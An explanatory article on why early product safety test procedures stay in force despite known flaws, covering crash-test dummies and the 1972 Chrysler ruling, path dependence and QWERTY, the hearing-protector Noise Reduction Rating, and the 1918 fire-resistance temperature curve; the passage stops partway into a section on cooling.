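# Lock-in of early test procedures in product safety

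## What is a codified test procedure, and when is it locked in?

Product safety rules set how well cars, helmets, building materials, chemicals and other goods must protect people. Enforcing these rules requires measuring that protection with a test procedure, a set of written instructions that specifies what a laboratory tests, under which conditions and with which instrument, what it measures and what counts as a pass. A procedure is codified when it is part of a law, regulation, formal standard or rating protocol that manufacturers must follow or do follow in practice. The first procedure for a hazard often dates from a time when engineers knew little about that hazard, and some early procedures stayed in force for decades after their flaws were published. Fire laboratories still heat walls and beams along a temperature curve from 1918, and crash tests have long relied on dummies modelled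 on an average man. A procedure is locked in when it stays required despite a documented flaw and an available better method, because replacing it is costly or slow.

### The parts of a test

Around 1970 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for cars, wrote a frontal crash test into its Standard 208 on occupant protection. The specimen, meaning the thing under test, was a new car. The conditions were a head-on crash into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour. The surrogate, meaning the stand-in for the person or event of concern, was a dummy that imitated the size, shape, mass and movement of a human body. The measured quantities were the forces on the dummy's head and the deceleration of its chest. The pass limits, which the agency called injury criteria, were maximum values for these measurements.

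Other safety tests have the same parts. In a fire test, for example, the surrogate is a furnace, which stands in for a burning room. Any part can be flawed. The dummy may have the wrong body, the conditions may be milder than real use, or a good instrument may measure something that has little to do with injury. Replacing one part usually means resetting others, because a pass limit chosen for one dummy means something different on a dummy with a softer chest.

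### Repeatability, reproducibility and representativeness

Two laboratories that follow the same test procedure on the same product will rarely get exactly the same number. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* distinguishes two extremes of this scatter. Repeatability is the scatter that remains when every factor that influences the result stays constant, and reproducibility is the scatter when some or all of those factors vary. *Form and Style for ASTM Standards* (2022), the drafting manual of ASTM International, a large American standards body, specifies the conditions for each. Repeatability there means one operator, one laboratory, the same equipment and the shortest practicable time between tests, while reproducibility means different operators with different equipment in different laboratories.

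Both are easy to measure. A committee divides one uniform batch of material, sends the pieces to several laboratories and computes the standard deviation of their results. ASTM committees must then state 95% limits, which are 2.8 times the standard deviation. These limits apply to the difference between two results, which has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single result. Since 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, the factor is 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8. If a method's reproducibility standard deviation is 2 degrees, results from two laboratories should differ by more than 5.6 degrees only about one time in twenty.

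Representativeness is how well the test's conditions and measurements match the harm that occurs in real use. Laboratories can't establish it by exchanging samples. They need injury records, or measurements in homes and on roads, and an argument that connects this evidence to the laboratory reading and accounts for the different ways people use products. Representativeness also differs from what ISO calls "trueness", the closeness of the average result to an accepted reference value, because a test can measure accurately under conditions that don't match real use.

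The ASTM manual sets different requirements for a test's precision and its relevance. Committees normally have to back a numerical statement of precision with an interlaboratory study and keep the data on file, although a test that only returns pass or fail may carry a statement that no information on precision exists. They explain the test's relevance in prose, under the heading "Significance and Use". Fire tests must carry a caveat that the result alone does not cover everything needed to judge the risk in an actual fire.

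Courts also find it easier to judge whether a test is repeatable than whether it is realistic. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), car makers challenged Standard 208, and the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit had to decide whether the crash test was "objective", as the statute required. The judges took the word to mean that a test gives identical results when its conditions are exactly duplicated, and that compliance is decided by instrument readings and not by anyone's opinion. The dummy did not meet this definition because its specification allowed a neck that was anything from very stiff to very flexible, which changed the forces on the head, and was similarly loose about the chest. The court struck the dummy out of the standard and delayed the requirement for automatic protection, such as airbags, until NHTSA had specified a better one. The manufacturers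 had also argued that the dummy was a poor predictor of how a human body responds, but the court did not decide that point. A dummy with a precisely specified neck would therefore have met the court's objection even if the neck was quite unlike a human's.

A practical worry lay behind the ruling. In July 1971 a car maker's lawyer had asked NHTSA whether a car would count as failing if it failed the agency's test but passed the maker's own, solely because their dummies differed slightly. A manufacturer facing penalties needs to know the answer before it builds the car. Judge Miller dissented in part, warning that the decision would indefinitely postpone a device likely to save lives.

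### A worked example

ECOS, an environmental coalition that works on standards, says a test method must produce reliable and repeatable results, but that this alone is not enough.

Suppose a regulator wants oven gloves to protect a hand that holds a hot dish. Most burns happen when the glove is damp, and a glove is safe if its inside warms by no more than 20 °C in ten seconds while damp. One laboratory proposes a dry test with readings within 5% of the glove's true dry value, and another proposes a damp test with readings within 20% of the true damp value. Both tests use 20 °C as the pass limit.

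| Glove | True warming, dry | True warming, damp | Dry test (±5%) | Damp test (±20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicone (safe) | 16 °C | 18 °C | Reads 15.2–16.8: passes | Reads 14.4–21.6: may wrongly fail |
| Wool (slightly unsafe) | 18 °C | 22 °C | Reads 17.1–18.9: always wrongly passes | Reads 17.6–26.4: may wrongly pass |
| Cotton (dangerous) | 15 °C | 30 °C | Reads 14.3–15.8: always wrongly passes | Reads 24–36: always fails |

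All three gloves pass the dry test every time, in every laboratory, and the most dangerous one gets the best score. The damp test can also give wrong results, but only near the limit. Because its readings can be up to 20% too low, a glove whose true damp warming is between 20 and 25 °C can wrongly pass, but one that warms by more than 25 °C always fails.

The regulator can also compensate for the damp test's errors. Averaging sixteen readings cuts random scatter to a quarter but does not remove any constant offset between laboratories. Lowering the pass limit to 16 °C would stop every unsafe glove but reject more safe ones. Averaging does not help with the dry test. A stricter dry limit helps only to the extent that gloves that do well dry also do well damp, and a glove that warms by 10 °C dry and 30 °C damp would pass under almost any limit. Yet the dry test would look four times better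 in an interlaboratory study. The maker of the silicone glove might also prefer the dry test, since a safe product can fail a single damp reading by chance.

### Kinds of codification

How binding a test procedure is depends on the type of document that contains it. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade defines technical regulations as mandatory and standards as voluntary. In practice, many standards are more binding than this because buyers write them into purchase contracts. Regulators can also make a standard mandatory by citing it in a regulation, usually in one fixed edition, which lawyers call incorporation by reference.

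Standard 208 did this with its dummy. The dummy's specification was J963, a recommended practice of SAE, the American society of automotive engineers. In May 1971, SAE's own dummy subcommittee noted that J963 described a research tool in general terms and could serve only as a guide. By then NHTSA had made it part of a federal requirement.

European law has an intermediate form, the harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that meets it also meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A manufacturer can usually take another route, but must then show that the product complies.

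Rating protocols have the least legal force. Besides its compliance tests, NHTSA runs the New Car Assessment Program. According to *Department of Transportation Crash Tests*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, the program is meant to tell consumers how cars compare in crash safety. A car with a poor rating can stay on sale, but its maker may redesign it if buyers look at the ratings.

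The kind of codification also affects whether a test stays up to date. ASTM committees must review each standard every five years and then revise, reapprove or withdraw it. Reapproval leaves the text unchanged, and a regulation that cites a fixed edition keeps that edition in force even after the committee has revised or withdrawn the standard.

### Lock-in and replacement lag

An old test is not locked in merely because it is old. Three conditions have to hold together:

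- Someone has published evidence that the procedure misjudges the harm it is meant to control.
- A better method is available, as a written procedure that other laboratories can run and with evidence that it does better. A promising idea in a journal does not count.
- A regulation, standard or rating protocol still requires the old procedure.

The J963 dummy met the first and third conditions but not the second. NHTSA admitted the dummy's defects but defended it as the most complete specification available, and the agency was still sponsoring research on a successor when the court intervened.

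Replacement lag is the number of years from the publication of evidence that a test is flawed to the end of its required use. The year a better method became available divides this lag in two. For example, suppose researchers publish a flaw in 1980, a better test is ready in 1995 and the old one stops being compulsory in 2010. The lag is 30 years, but lock-in can explain only the last 15, because there was nothing to switch to before 1995. If the old test is still compulsory, the lag so far is a minimum.

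All of these dates are less clear-cut than they look. Early criticism may be weak and confirmation may come much later, one country may drop a test that another keeps, and the parties often dispute when a better method became available.

### Why old tests survive

An old test may survive because it is still adequate, with a flaw that seldom changes which products pass. If every oven glove on the market were silicone, for example, the dry test would do little harm. Running the old and new tests on the same products, or checking how approved products perform in use, can show whether the old test is still adequate.

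The successor test may also be unproven. It looks more realistic, but laboratories have yet to show that they get the same results as each other with it, or that its readings track real harm better than the existing test's.

An old test may also stay in use because switching would cost too much, even when a better test is ready. Laboratories would have to buy equipment, manufacturers would have to retest or redesign products, and old results would no longer be comparable with new ones. Strictly speaking, only this case is lock-in. Keeping the old test is not necessarily a mistake, since a small gain in safety may not justify a large expense.

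Real cases mix the three, as a long European dispute over vacuum cleaners illustrates. The dispute concerned energy labels rather than safety, but it involved the same kind of choice between tests. In 2013 the Commission adopted a label based on tests with an empty dust receptacle. Dyson, which makes bagless machines, objected that bagged cleaners lose performance as the bag fills. The EU's General Court annulled the regulation in 2018 because the law required representative tests, with conditions as close as possible to actual use (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Energy labelling of vacuum cleaners*, 2024). Dyson then claimed €176.1 million in damages and lost, with the final ruling in 2024.

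The damages case depended largely on whether a better test had been ready. Section 5.9 of a 2013 European standard contained an alternative, in which the laboratory feeds test dust into the cleaner until its "full" indicator comes on, the pressure inside has dropped by 40%, or the dust reaches 100 grams per litre of usable volume. The General Court reasoned in *Dyson and Others v Commission* (2021) that different models could therefore stop at different levels of filling. The method could show how one cleaner's performance declines, but it was a poor basis for comparing models on a label. Minutes of an international working group from 2008 and 2012 also recorded doubts about whether laboratories could reproduce the results. When the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal in 2014, it left out section 5.9.

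Dyson had good replies. Consumer associations and independent testing agencies already used dust-loaded tests, and the Commission itself relied on section 5.9 in a companion regulation. In 2017 the EU's highest court had rejected an earlier finding that no such test was reproducible, but neither that court nor the judges who annulled the label in 2018 settled whether one was. The 2021 ruling found only that there had been legitimate doubts about the method's validity at the time, which was enough to excuse the Commission's choice.

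Dyson said a better method existed in 2013, but the Commission said it was not yet available. Settling such a disagreement takes round-robin trials, in which several laboratories test the same sample. CENELEC, the body that wrote the standard, had warned that its experts would hesitate to put any draft to a vote without them. If nobody pays for these trials, a new method can stay unproven for years, and it becomes hard to tell whether the old test remains in place because of the missing proof or the cost of switching.

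## How do early test procedures become hard to replace?

Early choices of technical standards, such as keyboard layouts and railway gauges, have lasted for generations. Economists call this path dependence and usually attribute it to increasing returns, meaning that a standard becomes more useful to each new user as more people adopt it. The same effect helps keep old test procedures in place, and legal obstacles also make them hard to replace.

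### Increasing returns

The best-known example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), Christopher Sholes spent about six years from 1867 rearranging the keys so that the metal typebars would jam less often. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival machines without typebars were on sale by that decade, some with a more sensible layout. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main producers of these rivals began offering QWERTY too.

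David's explanation centres on touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and used the QWERTY layout from the start. A typewriter became more valuable to employers if typists knew its layout, and typists had more reason to learn a layout that employers already used. Typists could not easily retrain, whereas manufacturers could cheaply rearrange keys, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists knew.

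Early safety tests become hard to replace as skills, standards and data build up around them. A crash dummy, for example, is of little use without technicians who can set it up, pass/fail limits that suit its particular response, and earlier results for comparison. Each approval also shows manufacturers what a passing design looks like and gives regulators a precedent. Little of this transfers automatically to a new dummy.

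Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that chance can decide which technology wins. An earlier version of the model, in Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, has users choosing one at a time between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. For someone who prefers A, the two are worth:

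- A: a + r × (number of earlier A users)
- B: b + r × (number of earlier B users)

For someone who prefers A, a is larger than b, and r is the benefit from each earlier user. This person switches to B only when B's lead exceeds (a − b)/r users, and a similar threshold applies to people who prefer B. While the lead is small, everyone chooses the option they prefer, and the lead drifts up and down like the number of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses. Eventually a chance run pushes the lead past one of the thresholds, and from then on everyone picks the leader. A regulation that requires one test bypasses this random process by giving that test all the users at once.

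### What a switch costs

Suppose a test method is worth 10 points to a manufacturer plus 0.1 for every approval on file, and a newer, more realistic method is worth 14 plus 0.1 per approval. With 100 approvals, the old method is worth 20. The first manufacturer to use the new one gets only 14, so no manufacturer wants to switch first. The new method matches the old one after 60 approvals, if the old one gains none in the meantime.

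A regulator could make everyone switch on the same day, but that may still be expensive. Suppose approvals count only while a product is on sale, 100 products are on sale at any time, and manufacturers replace ten of them each year.

| | Keep the old method | Switch, old approvals don't count | Switch, old approvals carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20 | 14 | 24 |
| Year 7 | 20 | 20 | 24 |
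| Year 11 onwards | 20 | 24 | 24 |

If old approvals don't count under the new method, switching leaves manufacturers worse off for six years, and the later gains make up for those losses only in year 14. If the approvals do carry over, perhaps because laboratories have shown how to convert old results into new ones, the new method is better from the first day. Without such a conversion, it would be better from the first day only if its basic value rose from 14 to more than 20.

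### Harmless persistence and remediable error

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that markets often get stuck with bad standards. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than the Dvorak layout, which David had treated as superior. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing on Dvorak repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. The dispute continues, with Galbraith and Kay (2025) arguing in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* that David's article spread two important misconceptions.

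Their more general objection is that persistence alone proves little. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- **First degree:** an early choice persists, but it is as good as any alternative.
- **Second degree:** the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this at the time, and changing it now would cost more than it is worth.
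- **Third degree:** people know of a better option whose benefits exceed the cost of switching, and still fail to take it. Only this is a "remediable" error.

In the worked example, a regulator that keeps the old method is making a mistake that can be corrected if existing approvals would carry over to the new one. If they would not carry over, and an even better method is likely within ten years, keeping the old method may be sensible.

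Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that markets tend to correct fixable errors because someone can profit from fixing them. They reworked a table of Arthur's in which technology A is worth 10 to its first user and technology B only 4, although B is better once enough people use it. If each technology had an owner who expected 100 users, B's owner could afford to spend up to 2,090 on attracting early users and A's owner only 1,450, so B should win despite being worth less at first.

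Official test methods seldom have an owner who could invest in promoting them. Before adopting a dummy, NHTSA makes sure that its drawings are free of patents and other proprietary claims, according to *The Process of Evaluation and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies* by Rhule, Rhule and Donnelly. This keeps one company from controlling a legal requirement, but it also means that nobody can recover the cost of promoting a better design by charging for its use. Dummy makers can still profit from selling the hardware.

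Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, are less confident about law than about markets, because nobody can profit from a better legal rule quite as an entrepreneur profits from a better product. They do note that when US states passed statutes for limited liability companies, the earliest version of a provision did not tend to become the standard. But the states could compare rival statutes in operation, whereas a national safety regulation usually prescribes one test for everybody.

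### Fixed editions and slow amendments

US agencies that want to make an outside document binding must follow 1 CFR part 51. Under this rule, the Director of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, approves one particular edition, which only an amendment to the regulation can replace. eCFR's *§ 572.31 General description*, which specifies the Hybrid III, the average-male dummy in frontal crash tests, therefore still refers to a parts list dated June 1998. Fixing the edition prevents a private committee from changing a federal requirement without public consultation.

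To amend a regulation, an agency normally publishes a proposal, invites public comments and answers them in a final rule. Even a small, popular amendment can take many years. In 2000 NHTSA added to its regulations a small female dummy whose foam-filled vinyl jacket represents the flesh of the chest. According to NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices, HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy; Incorporation by Reference* (2025), no manufactured jacket ever met the specification. The two sheets of the official drawing showed the breasts in different positions.

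In 2003 one dummy manufacturer asked NHTSA to change the drawings to match its jackets. The agency refused, saying the differences had no significant effect as long as the seat belt was properly positioned. Studies in the mid-2000s found that dummies from the two suppliers performed differently in the kinds of test Standard 208 requires. From about 2006 NHTSA worked around this by testing each car with the brand of dummy the carmaker had used.

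SAE published a common design for the dummy's jacket in 2013, and the next year car makers petitioned NHTSA to adopt it. The agency issued a proposal in December 2019 and a final rule in January 2025. All the commenters broadly supported the change, and NHTSA expected it to lead to no additional purchases by laboratories. Some of the delay was useful, since additional measurements showed that several proposed tolerances were needlessly tight. The same rule dealt with screws that worked loose in the dummy's spine and added noise to its readings. SAE had published a fix in 2011, but until the new part was available, laboratories had to take the dummy apart and retighten the screws by hand.

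Larger changes also need a cost-benefit analysis. Executive Order 12866, from 1993, directs agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of new regulations, and the White House budget office reviews the significant ones. The jacket rule was too minor for that review. Replacing an entire dummy is harder to justify, as the long effort to adopt a more lifelike model called THOR illustrates. An agency can price new equipment and repeat tests, but it has to predict how many injuries the new test would prevent. The existing test usually stays in force without a new analysis.

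### The demand for objective tests

The 1972 *Chrysler* ruling, which removed the J963 dummy from Standard 208, made it riskier for NHTSA to adopt a test before the instrument was fully developed. The agency had promised that if a car passed its maker's test but not the agency's because the dummies differed, it would not fail the car. The Sixth Circuit called this assurance "illusory" because officials would have to judge why the results differed. The court also held that the government could require manufacturers to invent a new safety device, but not to develop the test for it at the same time.

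The judges pointed to a solution that NHTSA had mentioned. The agency could legally freeze the dummy's design in detailed drawings because a dummy is a measuring instrument. In 1973 NHTSA created Part 572, a section of the federal regulations for dummy specifications, beginning with the Hybrid II, a much more precisely specified dummy.

Rhule and colleagues describe the elaborate approval process that every new dummy now has to go through. Engineers take several specimens apart and compare each part with the drawings, then test the dummies in the laboratory, on a sled and in cars. Changing one part can mean repeating earlier tests. For one instrumented lower leg, NHTSA tested several samples three times each and set the acceptable range at 10% on either side of their average response. This check shows whether the legs behave consistently, but engineers need separate evidence from human bodies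 to show that they behave like human legs.

The court's ruling immediately replaced a crude crash test with tests of seat-belt parts. In *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973), the Sixth Circuit described the earlier ruling as indefinitely postponing every option for cars built after August 1973 except belts with an ignition interlock, which stops the engine from starting until the front occupants buckle up. Without a valid dummy, the front belts only had to meet Standard 209, which covers properties such as the webbing's breaking strength, colourfastness and resistance to micro-organisms. Laboratories can measure these properties without a dummy, but the results don't show what happens to a person's head or chest in a crash.

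The *Chrysler* ruling favoured repeatable devices because manufacturers had won on the dummy's variability, not its lack of realism. Judge Miller, in dissent, would have read "objective" simply as "measurable", which would have given NHTSA more room to start with an imperfect dummy and improve it later.

However, NHTSA's approval process does require evidence of biofidelity. In a side-impact rule (Federal Register, 2006), the agency dropped a design feature that restricted the vertical movement of a dummy's ribs. Commenters had objected that the feature needlessly made the dummy less lifelike, and some had suggested other ways to make the dummy durable.

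### The Noise Reduction Rating

Earplugs and earmuffs sold in the United States carry a Noise Reduction Rating in decibels (dB), under a regulation that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in 1979. The regulation requires laboratories to use S3.19-1974, a 1974 method from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Volunteers listen for the faintest sounds they can hear with and without the protector, and the difference is the noise reduction. The rating formula then subtracts two standard deviations to allow for variation.

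The main weakness of the 1974 method is that an experimenter fits the protector, whereas workers usually fit their own. Subtracting two standard deviations accounts for variation among carefully fitted volunteers, but not for the protection people lose when they fit the device themselves. The dry oven-glove test had the same problem.

According to ISHN's *EPA's proposed revision of hearing protector labeling*, a 1996 review of field measurements by Berger, Franks and Lindgren found that the rating on hearing protectors overstates noise reduction by 5% to 200%, depending on the device. At 200%, a protector labeled 24 dB provides only 8 dB.

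OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, gives credit for only half of the labelled protection in some applications, according to EHS Today's *Hearing Protectors 2009*. This correction is crude because labels can overstate protection by very different amounts. If two protectors are labelled 24 dB, but one label is an overestimate of 5% and the other of 200%, they provide about 23 dB and 8 dB, and a buyer can't tell which is which. Halving the label gives 12 dB for both, which is far too low for the first and still too high for the second.

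Other regulation also came to depend on the rating. Suter (2003), a former official at both EPA and OSHA, recalled that the rating gained importance when OSHA amended its noise regulation. EPA's label then mattered to employers who had to protect their workers as well as to the companies selling earplugs. David found the same kind of interdependence between typewriters and typists.

The regulation did not keep up with changes in the test method. ANSI completed a revised standard in 2008, including a Method B that takes account of how inexperienced users fit protectors. OHS Canada reported that EPA had expected to issue a new regulation by the end of 2007, with perhaps a few more years for manufacturers to retest products and print new packaging. It published only a proposal, in August 2009. EPA acknowledged in *Product Noise Labeling Hearing Protection Devices* (2009) that the labelling standards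 had not changed since 1979, although the technology had. According to Morrison's *Sound of confusion*, the proposal had separate labels for three types of protector and replaced the single-number rating with a range.

Critics of the old rating did not all agree on what should replace it. ISHN's *Hearing experts to EPA* reported that the National Hearing Conservation Association called the existing method obsolete but wanted EPA to change the proposal so that labels would use Method B.

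EPA never finalised the proposal. eCFR's *Hearing Protective Devices* (1979), the government's continuously updated text of the regulation, still lists September 1979 as its source. Even ANSI says there is little information online about the current status of the 1974 standard.

The replacement lag is 30 years so far, counting from the 1996 review, including 18 years since the 2008 revision. Retesting costs and disagreement over the new method explain some of this delay, but probably not all of it. EPA phased out funding for its noise office in 1982, which left few people whose main job was to finish the revision.

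### Laboratories, committees and trust in a test

Laboratories have their own reasons to keep an old test, because their equipment is expensive. Rhule and colleagues note that a dummy should ideally last for many years and tests. A modification that fits existing equipment is much easier to introduce than a replacement. SAE designed its new jacket to fit the dummies laboratories already owned, and tests showed that nearly all the readings stayed essentially the same. In the terms of the worked example, the old approvals carried over. The old jackets were also running out, because the only major supplier had stopped making them in 2015.

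Shared habits can be as durable as equipment. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) compares the codes and channels through which organisations pass information to long-lived capital. A test result is such a code when a designer, a laboratory and a regulator all know what a reading means. A new test may provide better information, but all three first have to learn how to interpret its results.

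Many of the people who know enough to revise a test work for companies that sell the equipment or have to pass the test. After a merger in 2010, one company was the only significant maker of crash dummies. It asked NHTSA for more time to comment on the jacket proposal and supplied measurements that influenced the final tolerances. Industry experts can slow a revision by asking for more time, but they don't necessarily defend the old test. Car makers had asked for the new jacket, and an ANSI working group reviewed and approved *A new hearing protector rating*, a report to EPA with recommendations for a new label.

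Sociologists have asked why engineers accept a test as a stand-in for real use. Trevor Pinch argued in 1993 that every test depends on someone's judgement that the test and the real situation are alike in the ways that matter. Donald MacKenzie's history of missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), gives an extreme example. The United States tested its long-range missiles by firing them from California across the Pacific, but in a nuclear war they would have flown over the Arctic. Critics doubted that accuracy on one route proved accuracy on the other, and nobody could settle the matter by firing missiles over the Arctic. MacKenzie found that people who relied on the accuracy figures were often more confident in them than the engineers who produced them, because the engineers knew the weaknesses.

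*Epistemological Chicken*, by the sociologist John Downer, describes how manufacturers fire dead birds into a running jet engine before US aviation authorities will certify it. The engine must cope with one 4-pound bird, a volley of eight 1.5-pound birds and a volley of sixteen 3-ounce birds. It fails if it catches fire, can't be shut down or throws blade fragments through its casing. Real flocks vary endlessly, so engineers have to judge that these few combinations are representative enough. Artificial birds would make the test more repeatable but less like a real strike, though their designers can answer that a real carcass represents only a collision with that particular bird.

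Once regulators and manufacturers have agreed on such a test, engineers can certify the next engine without debating again how to test it. Each approved engine that flies safely also seems to confirm that the test works, although this is weak evidence if the engine never meets a large flock. A new test lacks this history, and its developers often have to earn trust by comparing it with the old one.

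Experience can still change a test. For example, the authorities raised the weight of the single bird to eight pounds for very large engines. Aviation provides unusually clear feedback, because an engine that breaks up after hitting a bird leaves wreckage for investigators to examine. By contrast, a worker who loses hearing over twenty years can rarely trace the loss to an inflated rating on a box of earplugs.

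## Why does fire testing still follow a temperature curve from 1918?

Building codes commonly require the walls, floors and columns of larger buildings to withstand fire for a set time, such as one or two hours. Laboratories measure this fire resistance in a furnace whose temperature must follow a prescribed curve, and the American version of that curve has not changed since 1918. Furniture flammability tests and the British classes for cladding that drew scrutiny after the Grenfell Tower fire deal with a separate property, how easily a material ignites and spreads flame.

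### How a furnace test produces a rating

To test a wall, a laboratory builds a full-size section and uses it to close the open side of a furnace. Floors go on top of the furnace as its lid, and columns stand inside it. If the part carries weight in a building, the laboratory loads it during the test. Technicians light the burners and adjust the fuel so that the average reading of several thermocouples (electrical temperature sensors) follows the curve.

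The test measures how long the specimen lasts before it collapses, lets flames through or gets too hot on the side away from the fire. Some countries report the three times separately. The Australian Steel Institute's *Fire Testing* gives the example of a wall rated 120/60/30, which must carry its load for 120 minutes, hold back flames for 60 and keep its far side below the temperature limit for 30.

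The American standard, ASTM E119, defines the curve by a series of points. The international standard, ISO 834, uses a formula, given in FSETools' *ISO 834 Standard Fire*:

T = 20 + 345 log₁₀(8t + 1)

Here T is the average furnace temperature in °C and t is the time in minutes. After 60 minutes, 8t + 1 is 481, its logarithm is about 2.68, and T is about 945 °C.

| Time | ASTM E119 | ISO 834 |
|---|---|---|
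| 5 minutes | 538 °C | 576 °C |
| 10 minutes | 704 °C | 678 °C |
| 30 minutes | 843 °C | 842 °C |
| 1 hour | 927 °C | 945 °C |
| 2 hours | 1,010 °C | 1,049 °C |
| 4 hours | 1,093 °C | 1,153 °C |
| 8 hours | 1,260 °C | 1,257 °C |

Both curves climb steeply, flatten out and never come down.

People often misread a two-hour rating as meaning that a wall will last two hours in a real fire. Law and Bisby (2020), in *The Rise and Rise of Fire Resistance*, report that Scotland replaced minutes with "short", "medium" and "long" in 2001, partly to stop this confusion.

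### From New York's floor tests to the 1918 standard

In the 1890s manufacturers were selling rival "fireproof" floors, and New York City began testing them in 1896. Gus Henning, chief engineer of the city's Department of Buildings, specified a wood fire of about 1,093 °C (2,000 °F) under a loaded floor for around five hours. That year the engineer Sylvanus Reed proposed a gas furnace and three test fires: six hours at 1,371 °C for warehouses, one hour at 648 °C for shops, and half an hour at 371 °C for offices and houses. Gales, Chorlton and Jeanneret (2020), in *The Historical Narrative of the Standard Temperature–Time Heating Curve for Structures*, drew attention to Reed's largely forgotten work. Reed never explained how he chose his temperatures, and his tests soon stopped, perhaps because no manufacturer was paying for them.

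In 1902 the city lowered its test temperature to an average of 927 °C (1,700 °F) over four hours. Henning called tests at this temperature "shams and frauds" in a letter to the *New York Times*. Ira Woolson, the Columbia University engineer who ran them, defended the figure by noting that the New York Building Code gave it as the approximate heat of a burning building. Babrauskas and Williamson, in *The Historical Basis of Fire Resistance Testing* (1978), found this argument circular, because the code had taken the figure from earlier fire tests.

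If a standard specifies only a temperature, two laboratories can heat their furnaces at different rates and get different results on identical floors. In 1916 and 1917, representatives of eleven organisations, including engineering societies, insurers and testing laboratories, met to agree on a national standard. They examined about a dozen temperature records from earlier tests and drew an idealised curve from them. The curve was closest to the later New York tests, but it rose faster in the first ten minutes because William Robinson of Underwriters Laboratories expected such a rise in some types of building and insisted on including it. None of the representatives knew how hot real building fires became. Experimenters in Europe had already burned out whole rooms and measured the results, but Woolson's committee did not know of their work.

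Woolson told a May 1918 meeting of the National Fire Protection Association that his committee had first presented the curve "purely as an arbitrary curve", according to minutes reprinted in *Fire Protection History* (Schulte, 2014). Laboratories had since used it for a year and saw no reason to change it. He had warned in 1917 that the curve should be as nearly right as possible, because after adoption "it will be pretty hard to change it".

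Cities were already waiting for the standard. At the 1918 meeting, John Ferguson, whose committee had two weeks to finish Pittsburgh's building code, asked how a column would pass. Woolson had left columns out because the tests on them were incomplete.

Gales and colleagues searched the digitised literature of the period and found no justification for the temperature points. A popular explanation is that they match the melting points of metals, but the 1963 paper often cited for this explanation does not contain it. Gales and colleagues suggest that the committee drew a line connecting New York's two earlier standards so that products that had passed the old tests would remain acceptable. This is a hypothesis, and the temperature readings from the 1890s could be wrong by 300 °C in either direction. If the hypothesis is right, the wish to preserve old approvals influenced the curve before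 anyone had adopted it.

The 1918 standard had better evidence for its limit on how hot the far side of a partition could get during a test. Babrauskas and Williamson trace this limit, 149 °C, to a laboratory study in which nine species of wood ignited at 157 to 195 °C.

The curve soon spread. In 1932 British engineers considered several alternatives, including a British one, for their own standard, BS 476, but chose the American curve. BS 476 later developed into ISO 834.

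### Ingberg's equal-area rule

Simon Ingberg of the US National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, wanted to know how the curve compared with real fires. In the 1920s he had two single-storey buildings put up, furnished them as offices and record rooms, and let the contents burn out. NIST's *Test of the Severity of Building Fires* describes how his team adjusted the window openings to make the fires as severe as possible and measured temperatures at up to 100 points. Unlike in a test furnace, temperatures rose to a peak and then fell as the fuel ran out.

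Ingberg therefore needed a way to convert a real fire into furnace hours. He proposed in 1928 that two fires are equally severe if they have the same area under their temperature graphs, above a chosen base temperature:

severity = ∫ (T − T_base) dt

For example, if the area under an office fire's temperature curve equals the area under the first hour of the standard curve, the rule equates the fire with one hour in the furnace. From ten burnout tests, Ingberg estimated that 49 kg of combustible material per square metre of floor corresponded to one furnace hour and 290 kg to seven and a half. Officials could survey the furniture and paper in a type of building and look up how many furnace hours its structure had to withstand to survive a complete burnout. A British committee used this reasoning in 1946 to choose one hour for offices and flats.

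NIST notes that Ingberg recognised the rule was an approximation. The rule still gave engineers a justification for the single curve they had adopted a decade earlier. According to Babrauskas and Williamson, nobody questioned its validity until the 1960s.

The main problem is that radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, which scientists measure in kelvin (K). Gas at 1,200 K (927 °C) radiates (1,200 ÷ 900)⁴, or about 3.2 times, as much heat as gas at 900 K (627 °C). Suppose one fire burns at 1,200 K for 30 minutes and another at 900 K for 45 minutes. With a base temperature of 300 K, roughly room temperature, the areas are equal:

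- Hotter fire: (1,200 − 300) × 30 = 27,000 kelvin-minutes
- Cooler fire: (900 − 300) × 45 = 27,000 kelvin-minutes

Under Ingberg's rule these fires are equally severe, but the hotter one radiates about 2.1 times as much heat in total, because it radiates 3.2 times as much per minute for two-thirds of the time.

Seigel raised this objection in 1967 in *The Severity of Fires in Steel-Frame Buildings*. He worked for United States Steel, whose customers had to pay for fire protection, but the physical argument does not depend on who employed him. He added that the effect of a fire depends on the material. The same fuel might burn for 30 minutes at an average of 1,260 °C or for 50 minutes at 871 °C, depending on conditions such as the air supply. The layer protecting a steel beam might break up in the hotter fire and expose the metal, but perform very well in the cooler one.

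Engineers have proposed many other formulas for converting real fires into furnace time. *A review of methods for determining structural fire severity* (MacIntyre, Abu and colleagues, 2022) describes such conversions as still widely used, despite significant concerns about them.

### Cooling, moving fires and different furnaces

Because the standard curve never falls, the test can't show what happens when a structure cools. A steel beam that sags or buckles in a fire shortens as it cools and can pull its connections apart. Law and Bisby attribute a fatal collapse at a car park in Gretzenbach, Switzerland, to cooling.

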